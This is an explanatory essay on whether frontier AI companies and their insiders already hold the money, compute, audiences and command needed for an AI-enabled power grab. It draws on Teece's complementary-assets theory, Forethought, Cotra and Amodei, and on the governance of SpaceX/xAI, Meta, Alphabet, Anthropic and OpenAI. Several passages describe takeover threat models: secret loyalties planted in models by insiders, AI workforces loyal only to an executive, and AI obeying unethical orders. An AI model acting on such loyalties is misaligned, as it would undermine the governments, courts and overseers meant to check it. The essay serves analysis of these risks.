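# Whether frontier AI companies already hold the assets a power grab would need

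## What a power grab needs besides capable AI

Frontier AI companies train the most capable AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which merged with xAI). Some researchers worry that a person or small circle with privileged access to such a model could use it to take control of a country. Sceptics point out that they would also need money, machines, customers, allies and armed force, which take years to gather. But the people who run frontier AI companies have been gathering several of these through their companies anyway, for ordinary commercial reasons.

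### Where a power grab begins

A power grab is an attempt by a person or small group to gain control over a state or society that law and consent do not give them. Examples include a military coup and an elected president dissolving the legislature. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, adds the possibility of a power grab by people inside an AI developer. They might sell AI systems that stay secretly loyal to them for use across the economy and the army, or use AI inside the company to gain enough wealth and resources to overpower everyone else.

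This definition is narrower than most in the field. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, puts the concentration of power and the unfair sharing of AI's benefits under one heading. One comment in the survey cites the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, now mainly AI companies, which make up 38% of the index. That is a great deal of wealth in few hands, but nobody seized a state to get it, and courts and legislatures can still give the companies orders.

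Market dominance can turn into a power grab when the state tries to end it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario in which a company replaces its staff with AI, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones to neutralise key officials. That is clearly a power grab, but the case is harder to judge if the chief executive builds no drones and simply tells ministers which of their systems would stop working during a break-up. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes this sort of leverage, in which actors control AI infrastructure that governments depend on and use it to resist governance. An honest warning about technical disruption is lobbying, but a threat to shut systems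 down unless the state drops a lawful order is a small power grab, since no law gives a supplier a veto over competition policy.

Lobbying is harder to classify. Forethought concedes that some misuse of AI on the way to a coup differs only in degree from legal activity. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives a borderline example, in which an AI-run campaign targets every member of Congress individually with offers of money and superhuman help for the next election. Parts of that could be legal. The members still vote and voters can still remove them, so it remains lobbying until the campaign bribes or deceives them. People will disagree about where persuasion becomes deception, and the definition does not settle that.

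Wealth can also build up slowly until a government serves the people who fund it. 80,000 Hours imagines a future where AI companies supply most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between one of them, Apex AI, and a rival, but a government council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. If Apex had merely grown rich and important, this would be a sad case of a weak state. It counts as a power grab because the council's models run on Apex's systems, which subtly favour Apex without anyone's consent.

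### What EMI lacked

In "Profiting from Technological Innovation" (1986), the economist David Teece asked a commercial version of the sceptics' question: why do firms that invent something so often lose the profits to firms that copy it? The paper became the most cited that *Research Policy* had published, according to a 1999 note mentioned on Teece's *Publications* page.

Teece's classic case is the CT scanner, which he describes in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper. In the late 1960s, Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British firm EMI, displayed a scan of a pig's brain. EMI brought its scanner to the United States in 1973 and did well at first. But the machine was far more sophisticated than ordinary hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training, support and servicing. EMI could not provide these itself or easily contract for them, and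 it was slow to see why they mattered. Patents gave limited protection, and rivals could take the scanner apart and copy its essential features.

Two of those rivals, General Electric and Technicare, already sold medical equipment and were known for reliability and service. GE began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead to Technicare, which soon lost it to GE. By then, new federal rules on expensive hospital equipment had also shrunk the whole market. Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize in October 1979, the same year that the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by Thorn Electrical Industries.

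EMI was a large company that made records, films and advanced electronics, and it had pioneered airborne radar during the war. But it owned little that a hospital radiology department needed. A long list of an AI company's assets may likewise include little that a power grab needs.

Service networks and sales forces are examples of what Teece calls complementary assets, which an innovation needs before it yields its value. He sorts them by the dependence between the innovation and the asset. A generic asset, such as the general equipment used to make running shoes, serves many purposes without being tailored to the innovation. With a specialised asset, the dependence runs one way. Container shipping, for instance, depended on trucking more than trucking depended on containers, because trucks can be cheaply converted to flatbeds. A cospecialised asset and the innovation depend on each other,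 as repair shops for Mazda's rotary engine and the engine itself did.

An asset's type predicts how hard it is to get. Anyone can hire or buy generic capacity. The other types require someone to invest in something that may be worthless if the partnership fails, so partners hesitate, and firms that already have the asset can set the terms. An innovator whose technology nobody can copy at least has time to build the assets it lacks, but EMI did not have that time.

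Applied to a frontier AI company, the scheme looks roughly like this:

| Asset | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Generic | It pays for nearly any project, and nearly any project can earn it |
| Data centres | Specialised | A frontier model needs halls of AI chips, while the halls could run another firm's model |
| User base | Cospecialised, for a chatbot company | People came for the model, and the model reaches people through them |

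The last row needs a qualification for Google and Meta, which had their audiences long before they had chatbots and would probably keep them even with a mediocre model. Their models depend on those audiences, mostly not the other way around. In either case, someone who holds only a model can earn money and perhaps rent chips, but cannot rent a hundred million daily users.

Teece wrote about profit, but when the goal is power, some of the missing assets have no open market. EMI could probably have solved its problem by partnering with a company like Siemens, whereas a conspirator cannot openly seek a partner with an army. However, Teece also observes that an innovator has much less of a problem if it is already a large enterprise that controls the relevant assets. The worry is that AI companies may already be in that position.

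### The bottleneck argument

The bottleneck argument applies Teece's reasoning to politics. It holds that a private AI lead turns into power slowly because complementary assets are scarce and slow to build. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, are perhaps its best-known defenders. They argue that a long causal chain runs from a more capable model to any effect on society, and that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They do not predict that AI will stall. In the essay behind the newsletter, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they separate "intelligence" into capability and power.

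*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists steps needed to turn research results into economic value, including successive physical designs, manufacture from parts that may be hard to find, trials, regulatory approval and sales. AI can do some of this work, but much of it involves other people, and it takes time. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, supposes a million times as many agents writing software and concludes that chip production and energy would soon limit them. They would then have to grow the whole economy.

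History also gives the sceptics some support. Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT, compares AI companies to the Pennsylvania Railroad, the world's largest freight carrier in 1876. Its president, Tom Scott, acted as though owning the rails gave him control of the market. When a railroad affiliate moved into oil refining, John D. Rockefeller took Standard Oil's freight elsewhere. A ruinous price war followed, then a strike that drained the railroad's treasury, and Standard Oil ended up with the affiliate's assets. Catalini thinks AI models are easy to learn from and hard to protect, so whoever controls the scarce inputs will win again. But this is evidence about profits, and a firm can lose a price war and still keep plenty of political influence.

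A power grab also faces obstacles that aren't commercial. The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished ideological, economic, military and political power. A LessWrong post, *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, uses his scheme and notes that the four kinds convert into one another less readily than one might expect. For example, a powerful FBI official may struggle to become rich or famous. Taking over a state has also required many people to cooperate, including soldiers who could refuse and officials who could stall. Forethought, which takes the danger very seriously, grants that building a significant military force is today "inherently slow and visible", and that somebody would notice a private army and shut it down.

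The strongest version of the argument compares how long a lead in AI lasts with how long it takes to gather the other assets needed to turn that lead into power. If gathering them takes longer, rivals catch up before the lead can be used. This can happen even if the AI is highly capable. Trying to gather these assets also alerts the people best placed to stop the attempt.

The argument assumes that better AI will not greatly speed up the gathering of these assets. Forethought expects that it will, and that a single AI project could eventually contribute more thinking to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. But that forecast is about AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and turning designs into weapons without human workers would also require capable robots. The argument also assumes that whoever attempts a power grab starts with none of these assets.

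### A rogue group with a year's lead

A rogue group is a small number of people with a capable model but no established company behind them. Suppose a dozen people secretly have a model a year ahead of everyone else's and want to control a country of ten million with a working parliament, a central bank and an army of thirty thousand.

Money is the easiest of these needs to meet. The model can write software for clients, trade or steal, and a year's lead in AI ought to be worth a lot at each. But every sale is risky, because people get curious about where work came from when its quality is unexplained.

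The group also needs somewhere to run the model. A few copies on rented servers can serve as a clever adviser, but running enough copies to act as a workforce takes a data centre. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stead and Hobbs, so the group will quite likely have to rent from one of them. That company could notice the group's activity through its billing records or security staff, and shut it down. Building a data centre instead would require land, power and chips, and would probably take most of a year.

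The group also has no audience. It can flood other people's platforms with persuasive material until the owners ban its accounts, or it can launch its own app. A popular app would be an asset, but few apps become part of a nation's daily routine within months.

The hardest thing to get is the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, often by making success look inevitable. But the group still has to recruit those battalions, and any officer it approaches may report the plot. Hacking could get around the officers only where the army already relies on autonomous weapons, and Forethought thinks no army relied on them widely enough in 2025. A group that takes the presidential palace also needs tax collectors, judges and bank clerks to keep working and follow its orders.

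These jobs can overlap, and an excellent model would help with all of them. Still, a dozen people seem unlikely to finish within a year, after which their rivals, and presumably the government, would have an equally good model. The bottleneck argument therefore looks close to right for a rogue group. But if the same dozen people ran a frontier AI company, they would already have the money, the chips and the audience, and would still need only the officers and the clerks.

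### Four questions about each asset

That subtraction is too quick, because it treats whatever a company has as something its boss can use. Four questions slow it down:

1. Does the firm hold the asset? It may rent its computing from someone else, or have promised its cash to suppliers.
2. Can an insider command it? Command is the practical ability to make a firm's assets serve one's own purpose, which is different from owning shares or holding a title. A transfer to a private militia would have to get past the finance department.
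3. Does it convert into political or coercive power? EMI's record business did nothing for its scanners, and some of an AI company's assets may be just as useless against a parliament.
4. Does it survive opposition? Stead and Hobbs, following Max Weber, define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, "including over the resistance of others". An asset that works only while nobody objects falls short of that.

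Both sceptics and people who worry about a power grab tend to skip the question of whether it could be reversed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that concentrated power in general does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such an outcome has to explain why the available means of correction fail. Catalini adds that governments can requisition or even nationalise what they consider too important to leave in private hands.

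An insider is a person with authority or privileged access inside a frontier AI company, and what insiders control varies a good deal. A controlling founder has enough votes to decide ordinary shareholder matters and can usually replace a hostile board. A chief executive without those votes directs the staff, budget and computing time every day, but the board can take away that authority at very short notice. Even so, Forethought expects that chief executives could demand unmonitored access to the most powerful models, citing reasons such as productivity, and that employees would find it hard to stop them.

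A senior engineer may work every day on training code that the founder has never opened, despite having no authority to sign a government contract or move a billion dollars. That access could let the engineer plant a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists instructions inserted by insiders among the ways someone might take over military AI. In April 2025 Forethought judged that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model undetected would be very difficult because it took so much technical work, and it regarded executives as the more likely culprits. Discovery would also hurt an engineer far more than a founder, because colleagues can revoke an engineer's access within minutes, while a founder with voting control keeps the company until a court or a government steps in.

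## The argument about company insiders and its critics

People who worry about company insiders accept the sceptics' starting point, that a capable model is not enough by itself. Their case has five premises:

1. A lead in AI needs complementary assets before it yields power.
2. Frontier AI companies hold most of those assets.
3. Some insiders can command them.
4. The assets convert into political or coercive power even against opposition.
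5. An insider can build, borrow or do without whatever is missing.

If all five premises hold, an insider could attempt a power grab without the years of preparation a rogue group would need. Most writers on the subject argue about one or two premises at a time, and some support one premise while weakening another.

### When a lead of months becomes a large gap

Premise 1 comes from sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor. Stead and Hobbs also lean towards it when they describe actors who gain an advantage by combining AI with something else, such as a government that uses AI with its existing security apparatus to repress its citizens.

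Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes the most direct challenge in *Could a company overpower nations?*, a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and that their chatbots are fairly interchangeable. But if AI starts to speed up AI research enormously, a gap of a few months will represent far more progress than it does now.

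As a hypothetical example, suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and capability on some measure doubles every year. The leader is then about 19% ahead. If capability doubles every month instead, the same three-month lead makes the leader eight times as capable as the rival on that measure. The rival will reach that level three months later, but by then the leader will have advanced further.

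Cotra thinks a company with such a lead would have a good chance of quickly developing AI vastly more powerful than its competitors' systems. If it sold this AI to the government, the police and the army might come to depend on it completely. If the AI had been trained to obey the chief executive, the government would then be like one staffed by double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. She calls this plausible, depending on how fast progress is.

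If she is right, premise 1 fails when a company's lead is large enough, but this doesn't help the sceptics, because the company would need fewer assets at the start if its AI could produce them. However, her post is short, and she doesn't explain how weapon designs would become weapons, which is where the bottleneck argument is strongest.

One way to prevent all this would be to keep several companies level with one another. Cotra is doubtful, because a tighter race leaves developers less time to make their AI safe, and because such a balance is hard to engineer. She is more interested in two other remedies:

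- Companies would have to sell any model that they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it.
- Companies would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise.

Selling the internal model would end the insiders' exclusive access to it. Customers still wouldn't be equal to the insiders, since a company with huge data centres can run far more copies than a customer can afford, and the sale might also give customers some dangerous skills. The rule that AIs must obey the law is aimed at premise 3, because an insider can't easily command a workforce of AIs that refuses illegal orders. Cotra says that both remedies need a third party to check compliance. One of her readers, Nate Sharpe, asked whether it would be simpler to stop before AI research reaches that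 stage.

### Amodei's ranking

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranked the actors he most feared might use powerful AI to seize or abuse power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres. He put AI companies fourth and admitted this was "somewhat awkward" for him to say.

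His reasons for including them are close to premise 2. AI companies control large data centres, train frontier models and know best how to use them, and some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. But he also says they lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". Much of what they would need to do to build an AI autocracy would therefore be illegal, or at least very suspicious.

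Amodei ranks the governments in third place on his list above the companies that make the AI, although most of those governments have no company that trains frontier models. They would have to expropriate data centres, often built by foreign companies, and run somebody else's AI. He doesn't explain the ranking, but he seems to think that being a state counts for more than having the best model. A chief executive might prefer regulators to look at governments first, though he could also have left his own industry off the list.

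Amodei describes four tools of AI autocracy: autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda, and strategic advice from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck". As an example of what companies could do, he warns that they could use their products to brainwash their users. A company could presumably also ask its own model for strategic advice without anybody noticing. Weapons and surveillance are harder to acquire, because a company has no lawful reason to run a private army or read a nation's messages.

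He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to turn their products into propaganda. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance is adequate, because it is meant to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud.

Premise 2 has limits besides the missing state. AI companies depend on a supply chain that is even more concentrated than their own industry. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. A company that lost its suppliers could keep running the chips it has, but it would struggle to expand. 80,000 Hours also points out that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. Although AI companies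 are rich compared with a rogue group, they are small compared with the governments they would have to defeat.

### Doing without employees

A chief executive's orders normally pass through people who can object, delay or talk to a journalist. Forethought's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could remove this obstacle and identifies three risk factors. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties, or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is very good at things like strategy, persuasion and weapons design.

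The report gives an example of how this might begin inside an AI company. The company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management persuades everyone that these would harm productivity. The system will then carry out unethical instructions as long as they are legal, including some that could later make a coup possible. The example is more believable than one with a villain because nobody has to be planning a power grab when the company rejects these limits.

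Loyal AI could also be very numerous. Forethought calculates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a single project could run one to ten billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person, which is equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. The calculation depends heavily on that assumption, and Forethought stresses that all three risk factors require AI much more advanced than the systems of early 2025. It thinks the danger is greatest when one project is far ahead, but still serious when several companies are equally advanced.

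This supports premise 3 well. It supports premise 4 less, because an AI workforce inside the company does not control the army. In the report's military and government examples, the AI systems end up obeying the head of state, who can plausibly claim that they should. A chief executive cannot plausibly claim this and would have to get the same obedience by deception.

Forethought also recommends safeguards that would make premise 3 less true, including security that holds even against senior executives and regular disclosure of how a company uses its computing power. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But it thinks that no leader could remove government oversight single-handedly, and that leaders might never consider seizing power without a clear opportunity.

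### Whether the government could stop it

The main objection to premise 4 is that a company is subject to a government's authority. Porcaro (2026) explains in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the US government can take a company. The Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government seizes private property, including corporate stock, but otherwise doesn't limit what it can seize. In Porcaro's simplest example, the government takes all 100 million shares of a company trading at $2 a share, pays $200 million, and controls the company. Shareholders might go to court over the price. Porcaro suspects that the government might get Anthropic for much less than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking in its stock market listing.

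This is a serious power, and a public company with registered shares and enormous buildings would be much easier to seize than a rogue group's hideout. But a government, like any other owner, can own a company without commanding it. If the state took all the shares, it could replace the board and dismiss the chief executive, but it might gain little control if the AI systems that ran the company still obeyed the old chief executive. Cotra's scenario is worse, because the government's own agencies depend on the AI they would be trying to control. Seizure would probably work well early on and badly later, so much depends on whether officials recognise the danger in time.

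Government seizure could also create a different danger by giving control of the AI to people who already have an army. A commenter called Linch told Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch might then decide what the AI systems should value and when the company may release them. Linch found this fairly concerning too, since it would bring its own problems of safety and concentrated power.

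### An estimate of the odds

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in November 2026 under the pseudonym nonplus, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total.

Both figures assume that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who saw only a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would cut the figures to about 12% and 4%, leaving aside what might happen if either fails.

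Most of the 23% comes from routes in which a head of government takes part. The biggest contributors are an autocracy that pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who joins forces with a top AI company. nonplus puts the company-only figure lower, chiefly because officials in the company's own government can watch its power grow and step in. nonplus therefore disputes premise 4 while taking the overall danger very seriously. Insiders still matter, because the alliance with a head of government needs one.

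The percentages are judgements, which nonplus describes as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are finer-grained gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can expose a mistake, but it adds no data, and the result can be very sensitive to one part. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company has a 50% chance of getting far enough ahead, then a 40% chance of hiding this from the government until it is too late, and then a 40% chance of defeating the government's response. Multiplying these gives 8%. If the chance of hiding it were 80% instead, the result would be 16%.

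The estimate should change with evidence about what governments can see and do. Regular inspections of companies' internal models would lower it, as would evidence that a government could run its essential services without relying on any one supplier. It should rise if companies began keeping their best models secret for long periods, or if the army came to rely on a single developer. Cotra's argument is also a reason to raise it, because a lead that grows within weeks gives officials very little time to notice.

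The two figures also cover only control of humanity's whole future. They exclude smaller power grabs, such as an insider taking over one medium-sized country or making one government unable to refuse a demand.

### Nine assets out of ten

Premise 5 looks like the weakest. Several writers have published scenarios in which an AI company's chief executive takes over a country, but a coherent scenario shows only that someone can imagine every gap being filled. An insider with nine of the ten assets a plan needs might still fail because they lack the tenth, much as EMI did with its scanner.

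Sometimes assets do add up. A company might threaten to switch off its services unless the state drops a lawful order. Refusing would be very disruptive if ministries depended on the company for ten services and only slightly less so if they depended on it for nine, so the threat would be nearly as effective. Assets also add up when they can do the same job, since money can be used to rent computing power, and spare computing power can be used to earn money.

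A coup is different because its steps depend on one another. Soldiers have to hold the capital while officials keep the state running, and extra money or chips can't make up for soldiers who stay in their barracks. A plan that needs every asset fails if even one can't be secured, and it can be unlikely to succeed even when each asset is likely to be secured. For example, someone with a 90% chance of securing each of ten necessary assets has only about a 35% chance of securing them all, if the chances are independent.

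The assets may not be independent, however. Officers deciding whether to join a coup care a lot about who will win. An insider who visibly holds nine assets may look likely to win, which could help them gain the tenth. This helps only if potential supporters see the nine assets in time to be persuaded and the government doesn't see them in time to act, which leaves the insider little time.

Whether an asset is indispensable therefore depends on the plan. For a coup, an insider still needs officers and clerks. AI might do much of the clerks' work, and Forethought thinks that replacing workers with AI could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective. But a company can't install its AI in a tax office or a court unless somebody with authority over that institution allows it. Officers are even harder to replace, and an insider who lacks them has roughly three options.

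**Building a substitute** means making robots or autonomous weapons. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could fall below $1 once production scales up, but says that robots able to match humans at all tasks require significant technical progress. Cheap robots would help a great deal, but they have to be made in a factory, where neighbours, suppliers and inspectors could notice them. This option works only if AI greatly shortens the time between design and mass production, or if the company already has an innocent reason to make the machines.

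A takeover **without force** is easier to imagine. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar described a future America where elections continue and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. In her scenario, people are getting richer and are happy to go along, while a small group of oligarchs behind the scenes decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people know and believe. Amodei also thinks it is possible to take over a country with surveillance and propaganda alone, without any moment when it is obvious what is happening.

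This plan suits an AI company because it depends much more on money and an audience than on troops. But voters can still change their minds, and the courts and the army still exist. The oligarchs have to keep persuading or deceiving people indefinitely, and one leak or one recession might end their power. If they never deceive anyone, it is unclear that they have seized anything, since people who knowingly vote for the oligarchs' friends have consented. Hadshar's oligarchs have real power, but it looks easier to reverse than power seized by a general.

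An insider without an army needs a partner who commands one, and nonplus's estimates suggest that an alliance with a head of government is the more dangerous combination. The insider must then trust someone who controls the soldiers and can probably also have the company seized. The partner has reason to worry too, because Forethought warns that a coup leader could later replace every human supporter, including their closest allies, with loyal AI. That makes the offer less attractive to anyone who thinks it through, and a general or minister who refuses can report it to the police.

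## Who can command a frontier AI company

An insider who offers a general or a minister an alliance must be able to make the company do what they promise. In law, shareholders elect directors, directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive gives orders to staff. The staff then carry out the orders or refuse. So someone can command a company through votes, board seats, executive authority or the cooperation of its staff, and few people have all four.

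### Ten votes a share

In most companies each share carries one vote, so a shareholder needs more than half the shares to guarantee a majority. Many technology companies give their founders shares with extra votes, which lets them hold a majority with fewer shares. If a company has 100 shares, and the founder's 10 carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, with a tenth of the shares.

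More generally, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the shares, at *k* votes each, casts *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*) of the votes. This is more than half whenever *s* is above 1 / (*k* + 1), so at ten votes a share the founder needs more than about 9.1% of the company. The founder in the example is only slightly above this threshold. If the company issued ten more ordinary shares, the founder would have 100 of 200 votes and could no longer win alone.

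Nearly half of the technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 (15 of 31) had more than one class of stock, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

A shareholder with a majority of the votes can choose the board, but those votes don't entitle them to give employees orders. To get something done, they have to be the chief executive too, or find a chief executive who will do it.

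### Musk, Zuckerberg and Alphabet's founders

Elon Musk comes closest to having every kind of command. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, estimated in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that he would hold 82.4% of its votes after its stock market listing, or 82.3% if the underwriters, the banks selling the shares, used their option to buy extra ones. The lower figure looks like the right one, because SpaceX later announced that the underwriters had used their option in full. Both estimates assumed that SpaceX would sell 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, and the final prospectus has the same price and number of shares, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR*.

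Musk can choose SpaceX's entire board. Holders of the company's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five of the nine on the board that Wang (2026) described for Reuters. Musk owns most of the Class B shares, so he can fill those five seats, and his majority of the total vote lets him fill the other four. He is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Only the Class B holders can remove him as a director, chief executive or chairman, so in practice he would have to vote for his own dismissal. CII (2026), an association of institutional investors, objected that buyers of ordinary shares would have "little or no voice" in how the company is run.

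Unlike the founder in the example, Musk also owns nearly half of the company's shares, counting his options, so wrecking SpaceX would cost him more than anyone else. He is also limited by his time. He runs Tesla and is involved in Neuralink and The Boring Company, so somebody else has to supervise most of the AI business. SpaceX admits that it has not finished putting in place the management, controls and procedures this business needs. That could make it easier for Musk to get his way there, or for a senior engineer to do something without his knowledge.

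Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chairman of Meta, and his shares carry ten votes each. In 2025 he owned between 13% and 14% of the company, which gave him about 61% of the votes. That percentage may have changed since then, but Meta would have to increase its number of ordinary shares by about half before he lost his majority.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, together had slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes in 2025, but neither had a majority alone. Their shares carry ten votes each. Alphabet also has a class of shares with no votes, so it can pay employees in stock without reducing the founders' share of the votes. The founders don't manage the company day to day, however. Sundar Pichai is Alphabet's chief executive and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and both depend on a board that Page and Brin can replace if they agree with each other.

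### Anthropic's special share

Anthropic described what it calls a "novel" structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before its own listing. The company has five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
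| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

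The single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general votes, so new stock can't dilute its voting power, which avoids the problem that the founder in the example had. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million Class N shares make up about 5% of the company. By those figures, each founder would own roughly 1.4%, and all seven together about 10%. An earlier report, repeated in The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. By either estimate, his financial stake is far smaller than Musk's.

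Amodei does not control the Class F share alone. Four of the seven founders have to agree on how to use it, so he and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, need two more founders. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, which would stop a new owner from replacing the whole board at once.

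The founders' 50.1% also lets them choose only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) explains that it is a "purpose trust", whose trustees serve a stated aim rather than named people, as most trustees do. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management, so they can't tell its engineers to switch off a model. Trustees who thought that Amodei was planning a power grab would have to get the directors they elected to dismiss him, or replace those directors with people who would.

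To stop an insider from misusing a model, Anthropic's trustees would also have to find out in time. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, says that Anthropic has to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. This would help if an insider tried to move a model out of the company, but probably not if the insider used it quietly at work.

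The same post identifies a more mundane weakness. The trust's four board seats gave it a majority of one, so a single vacancy was enough to remove that majority. In early October 2026 one of the four seats was empty, and the chief executive could break ties. The trust's three directors could therefore have voted against Amodei and the other two directors, lost on his tie-breaking vote, and had no recourse until the trustees filled the seat. loops was describing the rules before the listing, and Anthropic may have changed them since.

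It is also unclear who can overrule the trust. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, noted that stockholders could apparently change or abolish it, on terms Anthropic had not published. In late October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, still described those terms as undisclosed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely.

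For now, the need for employees' agreement is a decent safeguard against a founder with an unlawful plan, who would have to persuade or deceive thousands of people. It is less of a safeguard against a popular chief executive with a plausible story. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the company's employees threatened to quit, and he was reinstated within days.

### Four days at OpenAI

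On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. The board had the authority to do this. Altman had no controlling block of votes, and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, had no seat on the board.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Four days after the dismissal he was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

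Although staff are usually seen as a check on the chief executive, OpenAI's staff protected him from the directors, whose job was to supervise him. The directors kept their legal authority throughout, but they were about to lose the staff they had authority over. Like the staff, Microsoft had leverage that didn't depend on votes, because it supplied OpenAI's computing and could employ the staff if they left.

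Altman's case shows that an insider can keep command of a company without votes or a friendly board, if the staff and the main supplier prefer the insider to the alternative. It does not show that a popular chief executive can get away with anything. The board gave employees very little explanation for firing Altman, and many of them were about to sell shares at a high price, which a collapse would have prevented. If the directors had published evidence that he was planning to seize power, the employees who threatened to leave might have sided with the board instead.

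Anthropic's suppliers could have similar leverage. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Broadcom provides Anthropic with computing equipment, has offered to help finance the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November 2026. A supplier in that position can pressure a chief executive, or a board that has just dismissed one, regardless of the supplier's voting rights.

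In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. As with Anthropic's special shares, the size of the stake is a poor guide to control, because the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company under an agreement with California's attorney general. Altman therefore still works for a board that he can't outvote.

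Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so they are largely supervising themselves. Stokel-Walker quotes the law professor Ellen Aprill, who thinks it would be hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". The exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

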